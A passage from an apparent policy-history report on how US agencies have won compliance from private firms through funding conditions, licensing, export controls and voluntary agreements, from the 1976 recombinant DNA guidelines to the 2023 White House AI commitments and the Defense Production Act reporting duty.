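The scheme mattered most for large-scale production. The guidelines barred researchers from growing more than 10 litres of most recombinant bacteria without NIH's permission. That was enough for experiments but far too little to make a medicine for sale, and Eli Lilly, which was developing human insulin with the biotechnology company Genentech, was among the first to ask for an exception. Some members of the advisory committee were uneasy about these requests because they were mostly biologists with little experience of industrial fermentation, and because NIH would seem to be approving factories that it had no power to inspect. NIH later left most reviews to the companies' own biosafety committees.

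Lilly did not legally need the permission, so the companies must have had other reasons to follow the national guidelines. They could tell Congress that a new law was unnecessary. If neighbours or employees sued, a company that had complied could argue that it had taken reasonable care. Drug makers also had to consider the Food and Drug Administration, which had to approve their medicines before they could sell them. In December 1978 the agency announced that it intended to propose its own recombinant DNA regulations. Early in 1977 the Commerce Department had offered faster handling of patent applications to applicants who followed the guidelines, but it suspended the offer within weeks.

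The guidelines also became easier to follow. NIH lowered the containment requirements for many K-12 experiments in January 1980, lowered others that November, and exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines in July 1981. In the rule C ≤ B + pL, the chance of a federal law (p) had fallen sharply since 1977, but the cost of accepting (C) had fallen too. Companies might well have behaved differently if the 1976 guidelines had still applied when they were ready to build factories.

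There is little evidence of how many companies complied. Johnson wrote in 1982 that "most industries" had decided to follow the guidelines, but she gave no count. NIH could count the committees that companies had registered, but it had no list of all the companies doing the work, so it could not calculate what share had joined. It also had no inspectors to check whether registered companies followed the rules. Johnson's "most" is therefore a fair description of companies' stated intentions, but weak evidence of compliance.

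In 1981 two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines voluntary for universities as well. In February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Cambridge makes the guidelines law

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had legal power that NIH lacked, because local governments can pass ordinances to protect public health. Harvard University planned to build a laboratory there at P3, the second-highest containment level. Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected, and in July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work. It later extended the halt. The council asked a board of residents to examine the risks. The board included a nurse, a nun and the owner of a heating-oil business, and it questioned scientists on both sides.

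This prior review lasted about half a year. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. In February the council made the NIH guidelines and most of those safeguards binding on everyone in Cambridge, including companies, though companies in the next town could still ignore them.

The Cambridge council passed a wider ordinance in 1981, when biotechnology companies wanted to move in. Biogen opened a laboratory in the city soon afterwards, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of the industry. The companies came chiefly to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so they would probably have tolerated a good deal of regulation. Still, the ordinance assured them, as a voluntary scheme could not, that a company meeting the written requirements could go ahead. Federal officials who warned in the 1970s that local rules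 would drive the research away were wrong about Cambridge.

### The funding pause of October 2014

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or other agent to give it a new or stronger ability. They may do this to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, or to prepare vaccines. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. NIH had helped pay for both projects. People were still arguing about whether it should have funded them in 2014, when accidents with dangerous agents at federal laboratories alarmed the White House.

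On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause covered all influenza viruses, including mild ones. Researchers could still test natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to strengthen them, and could still work with isolated genes or computer models.

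Officials also asked researchers to stop work already under way, regardless of who funded it. They offered privately funded laboratories no reward for stopping, threatened no penalty for continuing, and set up no register of who had agreed. By the rule in the first section, a private laboratory would stop only if it would lose almost nothing by doing so or if its scientists thought it was right.

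The pause did not apply uniformly even to government-funded research. NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under it and wrote to the scientists in charge. In November the U.S. Government explained that work under contract had stopped, while the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. But a scientist who ignored the request would soon need NIH to approve the next round of funding, so the pause was less voluntary for scientists than it was for a company.

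The head of a funding agency could exempt a project by determining in writing that it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. *Nature* reported in December 2017 that the pause had affected 21 projects and that NIH had let 10 continue. The other 11, eight on influenza and three on MERS, had remained on hold.

Two bodies conducted the policy review. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory committee, was to draft recommendations. The National Academies, which are independent of the government, were to hold public meetings where other scientists could criticise those recommendations. Officials expected these steps to take six months and writing a policy to take three more, and they aimed to finish within a year.

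The deliberations took 38 months. The National Academies held their meetings in December 2014 and March 2016. Between the two, a company called Gryphon Scientific produced a study of about a thousand pages on risks and benefits. The advisory board reported in May 2016 that most gain-of-function research needed no extra oversight. It recommended a special review before agencies funded a small group of experiments that could create a highly transmissible and highly virulent pathogen, and it thought agencies should refuse to fund some work altogether. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, adopted its own framework that December. NIH lifted the pause the same day.

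Under the framework, a departmental panel reviewed any proposal reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. To meet the panel's eight criteria, scientists had to show, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks, that no equally effective and safer method existed, and that their institution could do the work safely. The panel advised the funding agency, which made the decision.

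Officials had promised to release the money only after adopting a policy. Gordon Arneson had drafted a similar condition in 1950, but Louis Johnson removed it. The officials' condition held in 2014 because the agencies that made the promise also controlled the funds, and they could keep the promise by withholding the money.

### The 2025 order and the policy that replaced the 2017 terms

The Biden administration published a broader policy in 2024. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 the day before the policy was due to start.

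Trump's order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directed officials to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and in others with inadequate oversight. They had to suspend funding for such research elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready, and they had 120 days to write it. In June, NIH announced that it was ending support for the foreign projects and suspending the others.

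The deadline was 2 September 2025. Later that month the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding some risky virology. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers all biological agents instead of three groups of viruses. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research, defined as research that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, and that could also cause serious harm to society. Research that only might produce such an outcome is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. Before an agency funds this work, a new independent review body must advise,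 ideally within 90 days, whether it falls under the ban.

Under the 2017 framework, a scientist could win approval for a dangerous experiment by showing that the benefits justified it. Now the scientist must still submit an assessment of risks and benefits, but must also change the experiment so that it never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research.

The penalties are also heavier. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years, and officials may treat one researcher's violation as the institution's. Recipients must accept that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for its money, so a university that certifies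 compliance carelessly risks more than one grant.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, explains that the suspension will end once both the guidance and the review body exist. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged projects as paused. By late November, more than 18 months after Trump's order, NIH had apparently announced neither the guidance nor the review body.

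### A real review, at a price

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, welcomed the 2014 pause as "really excellent news", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. One strong argument for the pause is that officials commissioned a broad study of risks and benefits only after they had stopped the funding, though they had argued about these experiments since 2011 and had introduced a special review for some bird flu work in 2013. The pause also gave researchers who wanted their funding back a good reason to take part in the study.

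Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, complains in *The Fauci factor* (2026), an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, that the Gryphon study came too late and that nobody ever weighed the risks against the supposed benefits. He is right about the timing but only partly right about the weighing, because Gryphon examined both sides and left the judgement to the advisory board. Stronger evidence for his view is that the department's panel had reviewed only three projects by 2022. There may have been few dangerous proposals, but NIH, which wanted to fund good virology, also helped decide which ones the panel saw.

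The condition caused delays. Unlike Reagan with the MX, the scientists who wanted the money in 2014 could not meet the condition themselves, because only officials could finish the policy. A 12-month process took 38 months and a 120-day one stretched to 441 days, but nobody in government lost funding as a result.

Some of the delayed work was fairly safe or plainly useful. MERS does not readily infect ordinary mice, so researchers who want to test a vaccine in mice may first adapt the virus to them. The 2014 wording covered such work because mice are mammals. NIH let 10 of 21 projects continue, which suggests that the original wording was too broad, though it also shows that the exceptions worked.

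The complaints were louder in 2025. The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations about the suspension of dozens of grants. Some of these funded research that has long been recognised as essential to public health, according to ASM (2025). The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, objected that the suspended tuberculosis studies had already passed peer review and met the existing biohazard rules. These groups represent people who lost money, and meeting the old rules does not prove that an experiment is safe. But their concern about the definition is reasonable, since almost any work on a disease could "potentially" make the agent more harmful. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for deciding which research the definition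 covers.

Even a broad definition can miss some research, because someone has to decide what it covers. In 2016 NIH staff asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group, whether the pause covered its work on bat coronaviruses, part of which took place in Wuhan. The staff decided that it did not, on condition that the group stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the natural one. In 2021 NIH said the group had been late in reporting such a result, which EcoHealth disputed.

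Private work is the larger gap in the law. Each set of conditions drew the boundary in a different place.

| Condition | Work the government pays for | Other work at a funded institution | Work at a company with no federal money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of 1976 | Must comply | Not covered | Voluntary |
| Guidelines from December 1978 | Must comply | Must comply, if the institution has NIH money for recombinant DNA research | Voluntary |
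| Pause of 2014 | No new money | Request to stop | Request to stop |
| Policy of July 2026 | Ban on dangerous gain-of-function research | Institution must look for it and report it each year | "Strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight |

How much this gap matters depends on who does the work. It was serious for recombinant DNA, because companies were going to grow the altered bacteria in far larger amounts than any university. Few companies have a commercial reason to make influenza spread more easily, so the 2014 pause probably missed less research, though nobody tracked how much.

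Trump's order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for research without federal funding, along with a legislative proposal if they lacked the power to carry it out. The July 2026 policy still left private research to a working group. It acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new statute, a point the law firm Jones Day (2026) repeated in a summary on 17 November. Even the main Senate bill, the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would create a board to review only federally funded research. For now, the government can warn companies that poor oversight may count against them if they apply for federal money. That may worry a small biotechnology company hoping for a grant, but not a company that never expects to apply.

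NIH is also replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines themselves. Under the draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a university that takes any NIH money would have to apply the new rules to all its biomedical laboratory work with biohazards, including unmodified disease agents. Committees could delegate the review of some low-risk experiments to a single member, which the current guidelines do not allow (NIH, 2026). The draft would not bind a company without NIH funding, but NIH asked the public how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

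## Pressure on private firms through other agencies' powers, 1962 to 2020

NIH had little influence over companies that did not want its grants. But most large companies need something else from the government at some point, such as a defence order, a telecommunications licence or permission to export. Officials with no authority over a company's prices, owners or products have often turned to whichever agency controlled one of these. President Kennedy used several kinds of this borrowed authority at once in April 1962.

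### Four days in the steel industry

On 6 April 1962 the two largest American steelmakers, US Steel and Bethlehem, signed a modest pay deal with the steelworkers' union. Kennedy's labour secretary had spent months persuading the union to accept it, so that the companies would have no reason to charge more. On 10 April US Steel raised its price by $6 a ton, about 3.5 percent. Five other large companies announced the same increase the next day, according to the calendar of events in UAW Solidarity's *'The Big Steal' That Failed* (1962), published by the car workers' union.

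President Kennedy had no legal authority to set the price of steel. On 11 April, he conceded in *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy 1962) that such decisions "are and ought to be freely and privately made". He also said that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were examining the price increase, the Defense Department was reviewing its purchasing, and members of Congress were planning inquiries.

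The New Zealand Press Association's *Steel Price Rises* reported that Attorney General Robert Kennedy ordered a grand jury investigation into whether the companies had committed antitrust crimes. A Senate subcommittee demanded production costs from 12 companies. FBI agents woke reporters at night to ask about a remark by Bethlehem's president, who had apparently spoken against a price rise shortly before his company announced one. *JFK and Steel, Bush and Oil* (Bradford, 2008) reports that the Defense Department gave Lukens Steel, which had not raised its prices, an order for three submarines that Lukens would normally have shared with US Steel and others.

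On 13 April two more companies, Inland and Kaiser, said they would keep their old prices. Bethlehem then cancelled its increase, and US Steel followed within hours.

It is hard to say which pressure worked. The antitrust investigation frightened the industry, but it was a poor bargaining tool because Kennedy said on 18 April that the grand jury would continue even though the companies had backed down. Offering to drop a criminal case in return for cheaper steel would have been worse. The Senate subpoenas had even less force. Some companies had still not complied at the end of August, when the subcommittee held a hearing on them, published as *Refusal of Certain Steel Companies to Respond to Subpenas* (1962).

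Defence orders were a small part of the steel market. A reporter at the first news conference guessed that the government bought about a million tons, roughly 1 percent of what American mills made that year. Kennedy had talked to his defence secretary about buying only at the old price, but he admitted that they had little choice of supplier while nearly the whole industry was raising prices together. Once Inland and Kaiser refused to raise theirs, the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and so could every carmaker. Kennedy credited competition and the public interest. Competition probably mattered most, though his officials had encouraged it by telephoning board members at companies that had not yet raised prices.

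Kennedy's victory lasted about a year, until April 1963, when the steel companies raised prices on selected products and he let them. Business leaders remembered his methods for longer. The economist Milton Friedman said the episode showed "how much power for a police state resides in Washington". The Constitution limits such informal pressure, especially when officials aim it at speech, but the companies gave in before any court could consider the matter.

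### Foreign takeovers before 1988

Kennedy's officials had to improvise, but President Ford set up a permanent body to deal with the recurring problem of foreign investors buying American companies. By 1975 oil-exporting countries were putting their new wealth into American shares and bonds, and some members of Congress wanted to restrict such investment. On 7 May that year Ford signed an executive order creating the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury.

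CFIUS was set up partly to prevent a law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020) cites a Treasury memorandum which said that the committee would "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions". In the rule C ≤ B + pL, p is the chance of a law. Most committees that bargain with companies want them to think p is high, but the Treasury hoped that this one would keep p low by reassuring Congress.

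The order, reproduced with later amendments in the National Archives' *Executive Order 11858* (1975), required the committee to follow trends, review investments that might have "major implications for United States national interests" and consider proposals for new laws. It gave the committee no power to stop a purchase. Some officials doubted that agencies could lawfully collect the information the order called for, and Congress had to pass a statute in 1976 to settle the point. The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

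It became busier in the 1980s, mostly because the Defense Department asked it to investigate particular deals. The department had its own powers and contracts, and the Congressional Research Service describes three cases in which these changed the result.

In 1983 a Japanese company tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel. The Defense Department classified the metals, citing their use in military aircraft, and the Japanese company withdrew. The power to classify information was designed for keeping secrets, not for screening investors, but a foreign buyer would have had great difficulty running a company whose main products it could not freely examine.

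The other two deals went ahead with conditions. A Japanese company bought a manufacturer of military ball bearings in 1985 after agreeing to keep production in the United States. In 1987 a French company sought to buy an American multinational's computer division, which did classified work. The sale went ahead after the multinational took back the classified contracts. These conditions addressed the department's concerns fairly precisely, and the buyers could accept them.

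In October 1986 the Japanese electronics company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the companies that had founded the chip industry in California. Opponents said that no other American company made chips as advanced as some of Fairchild's, which went into supercomputers, and that the armed forces would come to depend on a Japanese supplier. But Fairchild already belonged to a French company, Schlumberger, which weakened their argument. The opponents were also thinking about trade. Japanese chipmakers had been taking sales from American ones for years, and Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige complained that Japan was keeping American supercomputers out of its market.

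Baldrige and the Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, both opposed the sale, and Fujitsu abandoned it in March 1987 because it feared a political backlash. No official had blocked the bid, though people often say the government did. President Reagan could have stopped the purchase only by an extreme step, such as declaring a national emergency under a 1977 law, and he had not threatened to do so. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plans to Fortify Foreign Investment Panel Earn Praise, Scorn*, CFIUS was close to approving the deal.

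That fear was reasonable for a company with a lot of other business in the United States. Fairchild was a small part of Fujitsu's plans, while a long public fight could have harmed Fujitsu's sales of computers and telephone equipment and encouraged Congress to act against Japanese companies in general. Later that month, Reagan announced tariffs on Japanese electronics in a separate dispute over chips. So L, the company's loss if refusal went badly, was large even though nobody had said exactly what the penalty would be. The seller, Schlumberger, ended up selling Fairchild to an American competitor, National Semiconductor, for about $122 million, well below what reporters had said Fujitsu would pay.

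Some members of Congress were angry that the committee had been ready to approve the sale. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio amendment, which let the president block a foreign takeover. He first had to find credible evidence that the foreign owner might act against national security and conclude that other laws were not enough to deal with the threat. The Reagan administration had resisted an early draft that also covered "essential commerce", because that term could have covered almost any large company.

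Under the order that put the new law into effect, the committee had 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal and another 45 to finish the investigation. Companies now knew how long they would wait and what could happen at the end. Presidents had blocked only five investments by February 2020, but that count is a poor measure of the law's influence, since companies tend to withdraw or change their plans when they expect to lose.

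### Security terms for a telecommunications licence

The agencies that examined foreign telephone and cable companies had no such statute. A company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to carry international calls from the United States, land an undersea cable there, or take over another company's licences. The FCC must decide whether granting permission would serve the public interest. It has few experts on espionage, so it began routinely sending applications from companies with significant foreign ownership to an informal group of agencies, as Richards, Petro and colleagues explain in *Executive Order Establishes New Committee to Review Foreign Investment in Communications Companies* (2020). The core members of the group, which lawyers called Team Telecom, were the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense.

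Team Telecom could not refuse a licence, but it would ask the FCC to delay its decision, and the FCC nearly always did. The agencies then sent the company questions about its owners, its equipment and the people who could access its customers' data. If the answers worried them, they proposed terms. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Time on Their Hands*, these took the form of a letter of assurance or a longer national security agreement. Once the company signed, the agencies withdrew their request for delay and asked the FCC to make compliance a condition of the licence.

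This last step made the arrangement much stronger than a voluntary commitment, because a company that broke its promise to Team Telecom also broke a condition of its licence, and the FCC could revoke the licence.

One of the best-known agreements concerned Global Crossing, which owned a network of undersea and land cables connecting 27 countries. It went bankrupt in January 2002, and Singapore Technologies Telemedia, owned by the government of Singapore, agreed to buy a majority stake. The two companies signed a security agreement with the agencies in September 2003. Ten years later, The Washington Post reported that the agreement had become a model for others.

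- Global Crossing had to keep the equipment that carried communications within the United States on American soil and run it from there.
- It had to have a network operations centre in the country, which government officials could visit with 30 minutes' warning.
- Only American citizens whom the government had screened could handle its requests for surveillance. In many cases they could not tell the company's own executives or directors about them.

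The agencies wanted to keep foreign governments out of Global Crossing's network and secure their own access to it. Some of their terms went further than American surveillance law required of a telephone company. Congress had not voted for these terms, and a domestic company with the same kind of cables did not have to accept them. The agencies got them because Global Crossing could not leave bankruptcy under its new owner until the FCC approved the transfer, which it did the following month.

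Applicants complained more about the wait than about the terms. Team Telecom had no deadline, no published standard for its decisions and no duty to tell applicants how their cases were going. The law firm Kelley Drye called the process "unshackled" in *President Formalizes Executive Agency Review of FCC Applications and Licenses* (2020). China Mobile, which is owned by the Chinese state, probably waited longest, at more than seven and a half years. It applied in September 2011 to carry international calls, the agencies recommended refusal in July 2018, and the FCC refused in May 2019. Its case was unusual because the agencies seem to have decided that no terms would be enough. But an ordinary investor could also wait many months, and might lose its financing or its seller while a wholly American competitor went ahead.

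The delay gave Team Telecom most of its bargaining power. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement would cost a company $10 million and each month without a licence costs it $2 million. The company would rather sign at once than argue for more than five months, even if it is confident of eventually winning. The delay put pressure on applicants even if the agencies did not intend it. The agencies had few staff and many applications, so a review could be slow for that reason alone, and the applicant could not tell whether they were holding out for better terms.

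In 2016 the FCC proposed giving the agencies 90 days for a review, with a single 90-day extension (FCC, 2020). It had not adopted the proposal by April 2020, when President Trump signed Executive Order 13913, which replaced the informal group with a committee chaired by the Attorney General. The members now had 120 days for a first review and another 90 if they needed a closer look, or up to 210 days in total, 30 more than the FCC had proposed.

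Bressie (2020) warned in *President Trump Formalizes Team Telecom Process for Reviewing Foreign Investments* that the time limits had "significant loopholes". The clock starts only when the chair decides that the company has fully answered the committee's questions, so further questions can delay the start. Griffis (2020) also reported doubts in *Exec. Order Solidifies Team Telecom, But Gray Areas Remain* about whether reviews would become much faster.

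The order made it clearer that the agencies could reopen old licences, including those of companies that had never signed an agreement. A majority of the committee could vote to begin such a review. The committee can recommend that the FCC refuse a licence, add conditions or revoke one, but the FCC still decides, because Trump could not give the committee the FCC's powers by executive order.

Five days after Trump signed the order, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke the licences of China Telecom's American subsidiary. The company had promised in a 2007 letter of assurance to protect its American customers' records from unauthorised access. The agencies now said it had made inaccurate statements about where it kept those records. Its failure to honour the letter was a key reason for the recommendation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Team Telecom Advice to FCC to Bar China Telecom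 From U.S*, and the agencies thought that further promises would not help. In October 2021 the FCC found that the company had broken two of the letter's five promises, and revoked the licences.

So companies could be penalised for breaking the agreements, but the agencies were slow to check whether they had. Senate investigators reported in June 2020 that officials had visited China Telecom's American business only twice since 2007. Team Telecom had the most leverage, and was most attentive, before the licence was granted. Relations between the United States and China had also become much worse by 2020, and the company probably would not have lost its licences for the same breaches ten years earlier.

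### Stronger encryption in return for key recovery

Team Telecom asked for access to networks, and in the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted something similar from companies that sold encryption software, which scrambles data so only someone with the right key can read it. The FBI and the National Security Agency worried that criminals and foreign governments would use encryption to hide their messages. No law let officials tell an American company how to design a product for American customers, but the government controlled exports of encryption, which it had long treated as a kind of weapon.

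An encryption key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1996 companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The standard in American banking was DES, the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit keys allow 65,536 times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. Companies wanted to sell software with the stronger encryption abroad, and many did not want to pay to make two versions.

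On 1 October 1996 Vice President Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop *key recovery*, a system in which a trusted party could supply a user's key to the user or to officials with legal authority. IEEE (1996), the engineers' professional body, reported that Americans would remain free to use any encryption within the United States, and that products with key recovery would face no limit on key length. The lack of a limit was attractive because it would let companies sell products abroad that were much stronger than DES.

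President Clinton also moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which was friendlier to business. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (1996) published the rule on 30 December. A company went through these steps:

1. It submitted its 56-bit product for a one-time review.
2. It gave the government a plan for developing, making or selling products with key recovery, with dates by which it would reach each stage.
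3. It received permission to export for six months.
4. Every six months it reported its progress, and officials renewed the permission if it had met its targets.

The permission for new exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would lapse at the end of 1998. Officials hoped that companies that had signed up would have products with key recovery to sell by then.

The bargain was clever because the permission came in instalments, like the money for the MX missile, so a company could not take the benefit for two years and then admit that it had built nothing. A company could also begin exporting long before it finished the expensive part. But companies disliked having to renew the permission so often, since a foreign bank choosing a supplier would want to know that it could still buy the product the next year. The bureau acknowledged in a later notice, *Export licensing*, that several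 people had objected to the six-monthly reviews.

IBM and ten other companies joined with apparent enthusiasm, announcing an alliance to develop key recovery the day after Gore's speech. Businesses can use key recovery to open valuable files when an employee has left or forgotten a password. They have much less use for recovering the keys to live phone calls and messages, which they can repeat, but this was the kind of recovery that police and intelligence agencies wanted most.

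The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 1996), a campaign group, described the offer as the latest in a series of plans for government access to private messages. Technical criticism was more damaging. In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists argued in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a system able to hand over millions of keys quickly and secretly would be expensive, would give thieves a new target, and would be harder to secure than any similar system yet built. Nobody had a convincing answer. The companies would also have had to sell the result to foreign customers who knew that American officials might be able to obtain their keys.

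The bargain fell apart in stages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October 1996 | Gore offers two years of 56-bit exports in return for work on key recovery |
| 30 December 1996 | The Commerce Department's rule takes effect |
| July 1998 | A campaign group's machine finds a 56-bit key in 56 hours |
| 16 September 1998 | Gore drops the key recovery condition for 56-bit products |
| 31 December 1998 | The original two-year period ends |
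| 16 September 1999 | The administration agrees to allow most exports of any key length after a one-time review |

One reason was that what officials were offering lost much of its value. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, built the machine in the table for less than $250,000. At the same speed, it would have found a 40-bit key in about three seconds. By then careful customers wanted 128-bit keys, which they could get from companies outside the United States. Between 1996 and 1998, the value of permission to export 56-bit products (B in the rule) fell sharply, while the cost of key recovery (C) stayed the same.

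Officials also needed help from other governments, because an American company would struggle to sell key recovery abroad if foreign competitors offered strong encryption without it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery in March 1997. France, which had some of Europe's strictest encryption rules, announced in January 1999 that it would relax them.

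Meanwhile the companies were fighting the export controls themselves. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to loosen them. A federal court in California ruled in August 1997 that part of the licensing system violated the freedom of speech of a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, and an appeals court agreed in May 1999. A company that expected Congress or the courts to remove the controls had good reason to promise as little as possible and wait.

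Defenders of the policy could say that it slowed the spread of strong encryption, and that intelligence agencies presumably read some messages they would otherwise have missed. That benefit is plausible, though outsiders cannot measure it. But the bargain was meant to produce an international system of key recovery, which the companies had promised to work on and never built. Officials still control exports of some software and used this power again in 2026, in a directive to the AI company Anthropic.

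### Who could afford to wait

In each of these cases, a company needed or wanted a decision it could not make itself. What it gave up depended heavily on how long it could do without that decision.

| Case | What the company wanted | Who controlled it | Who was short of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, 1962 | Orders at the higher price | The Defense Department and private customers | The company, once its competitors stayed cheaper |
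| Fujitsu, 1987 | A sale without a political fight | No single official | The buyer and the seller |
| Global Crossing, 2003 | The transfer of its licences | The FCC | The company, which was bankrupt |
| Encryption companies, 1996 to 1998 | Permission to export 56-bit products | The Commerce Department | The companies at first, and later the officials |

In a negotiation, a deadline helps the side that can let it pass. Global Crossing had to complete its sale, while Team Telecom had no deadline for answering. Fujitsu could have waited for CFIUS to finish, but each month would have brought more hearings and headlines. The encryption companies had to report every six months, but officials had also set a deadline for themselves. At the end of 1998, they would have to stop 56-bit exports by every company that had failed to build key recovery.

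The agency responsible for a decision must also be willing to withhold it. The FCC lost almost nothing by leaving China Mobile's application unanswered for years, since other companies were already carrying the calls. The Defense Department could still get its submarine steel by ordering from Lukens. The Commerce Department was in a much weaker position because part of its job was to help American companies sell abroad, and enforcing the deadline would have lost those companies customers to foreign competitors. It gave way three and a half months before the two years were up.

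## Voluntary commitments and testing agreements with AI companies, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023, seven AI companies that President Biden had invited to the White House made eight promises about testing, security and openness. Unlike the encryption companies of the 1990s, which had wanted export permits from the Commerce Department, they didn't need the government's permission under any US law to train or release a model. Over the next two years, American and British officials tried to add compulsory reports, testing agreements and a lease with conditions.

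### Eight promises at the White House

The first companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies promised *red-teaming*, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find out what harm it could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They also promised to work towards sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect the *weights* of unreleased models, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would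 need to run the model. Finally, they promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish a report on each major new model, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments were loosely worded. On information sharing, each company promised to join a forum and engage with governments "as appropriate". None promised to hand over a model before release or to wait for anyone's findings. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, so they would not cover the best model of a company slightly behind the leader. The September version fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own most advanced one.

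In return for the companies' promises, the White House offered no money, contract or permit, only a public event with the president and some credit for responsible behaviour. The companies also faced the threat of regulation. Officials called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises an "important bridge to government action".

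That threat was weaker than it sounded. A company's refusal to sign would probably not have made a binding measure much more likely, because Biden had announced that he would prepare an executive order and seek legislation regardless of who signed. The companies could hope that cooperation would lead to milder rules, but they probably signed mainly because doing so required few changes. The leading developers already tested their models and protected their weights to some extent.

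### A reporting duty under the Defense Production Act

Biden signed the promised order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. Most of it instructed agencies, but one part used the Defense Production Act of 1950 and applied directly to private firms. Besides the powers over contracts and supplies described in the first section, the Act lets the president demand information from industry. Someone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

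Biden told the Commerce Department to use this power on companies developing, or planning to develop, very large models that could threaten national security. They had to report three kinds of information:

- their training plans and how they protected the training from theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights and how they were secured
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done about any dangers it found

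Until officials wrote a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, about five times outside researchers' estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

The administration relied on the Act for its authority, and critics objected that Congress had passed it to secure military supplies, not to supervise software. The Act does cover information about industry that officials need for national defence, so the administration had a serious legal argument, but no court ruled on it. The duty was modest, since a company had to report its test results to officials but did not have to pass the tests or wait for a reply.

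In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun to collect reports from AI developers. The Defense Production Act protects information that companies consider confidential, so the public never learned how many reports arrived or whether officials acted on them. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. That ended the instruction to collect the reports and left the proposed rule without its purpose. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could try to use it the same way. The voluntary promises survived because they did not depend on the order.

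### How British officials got their access

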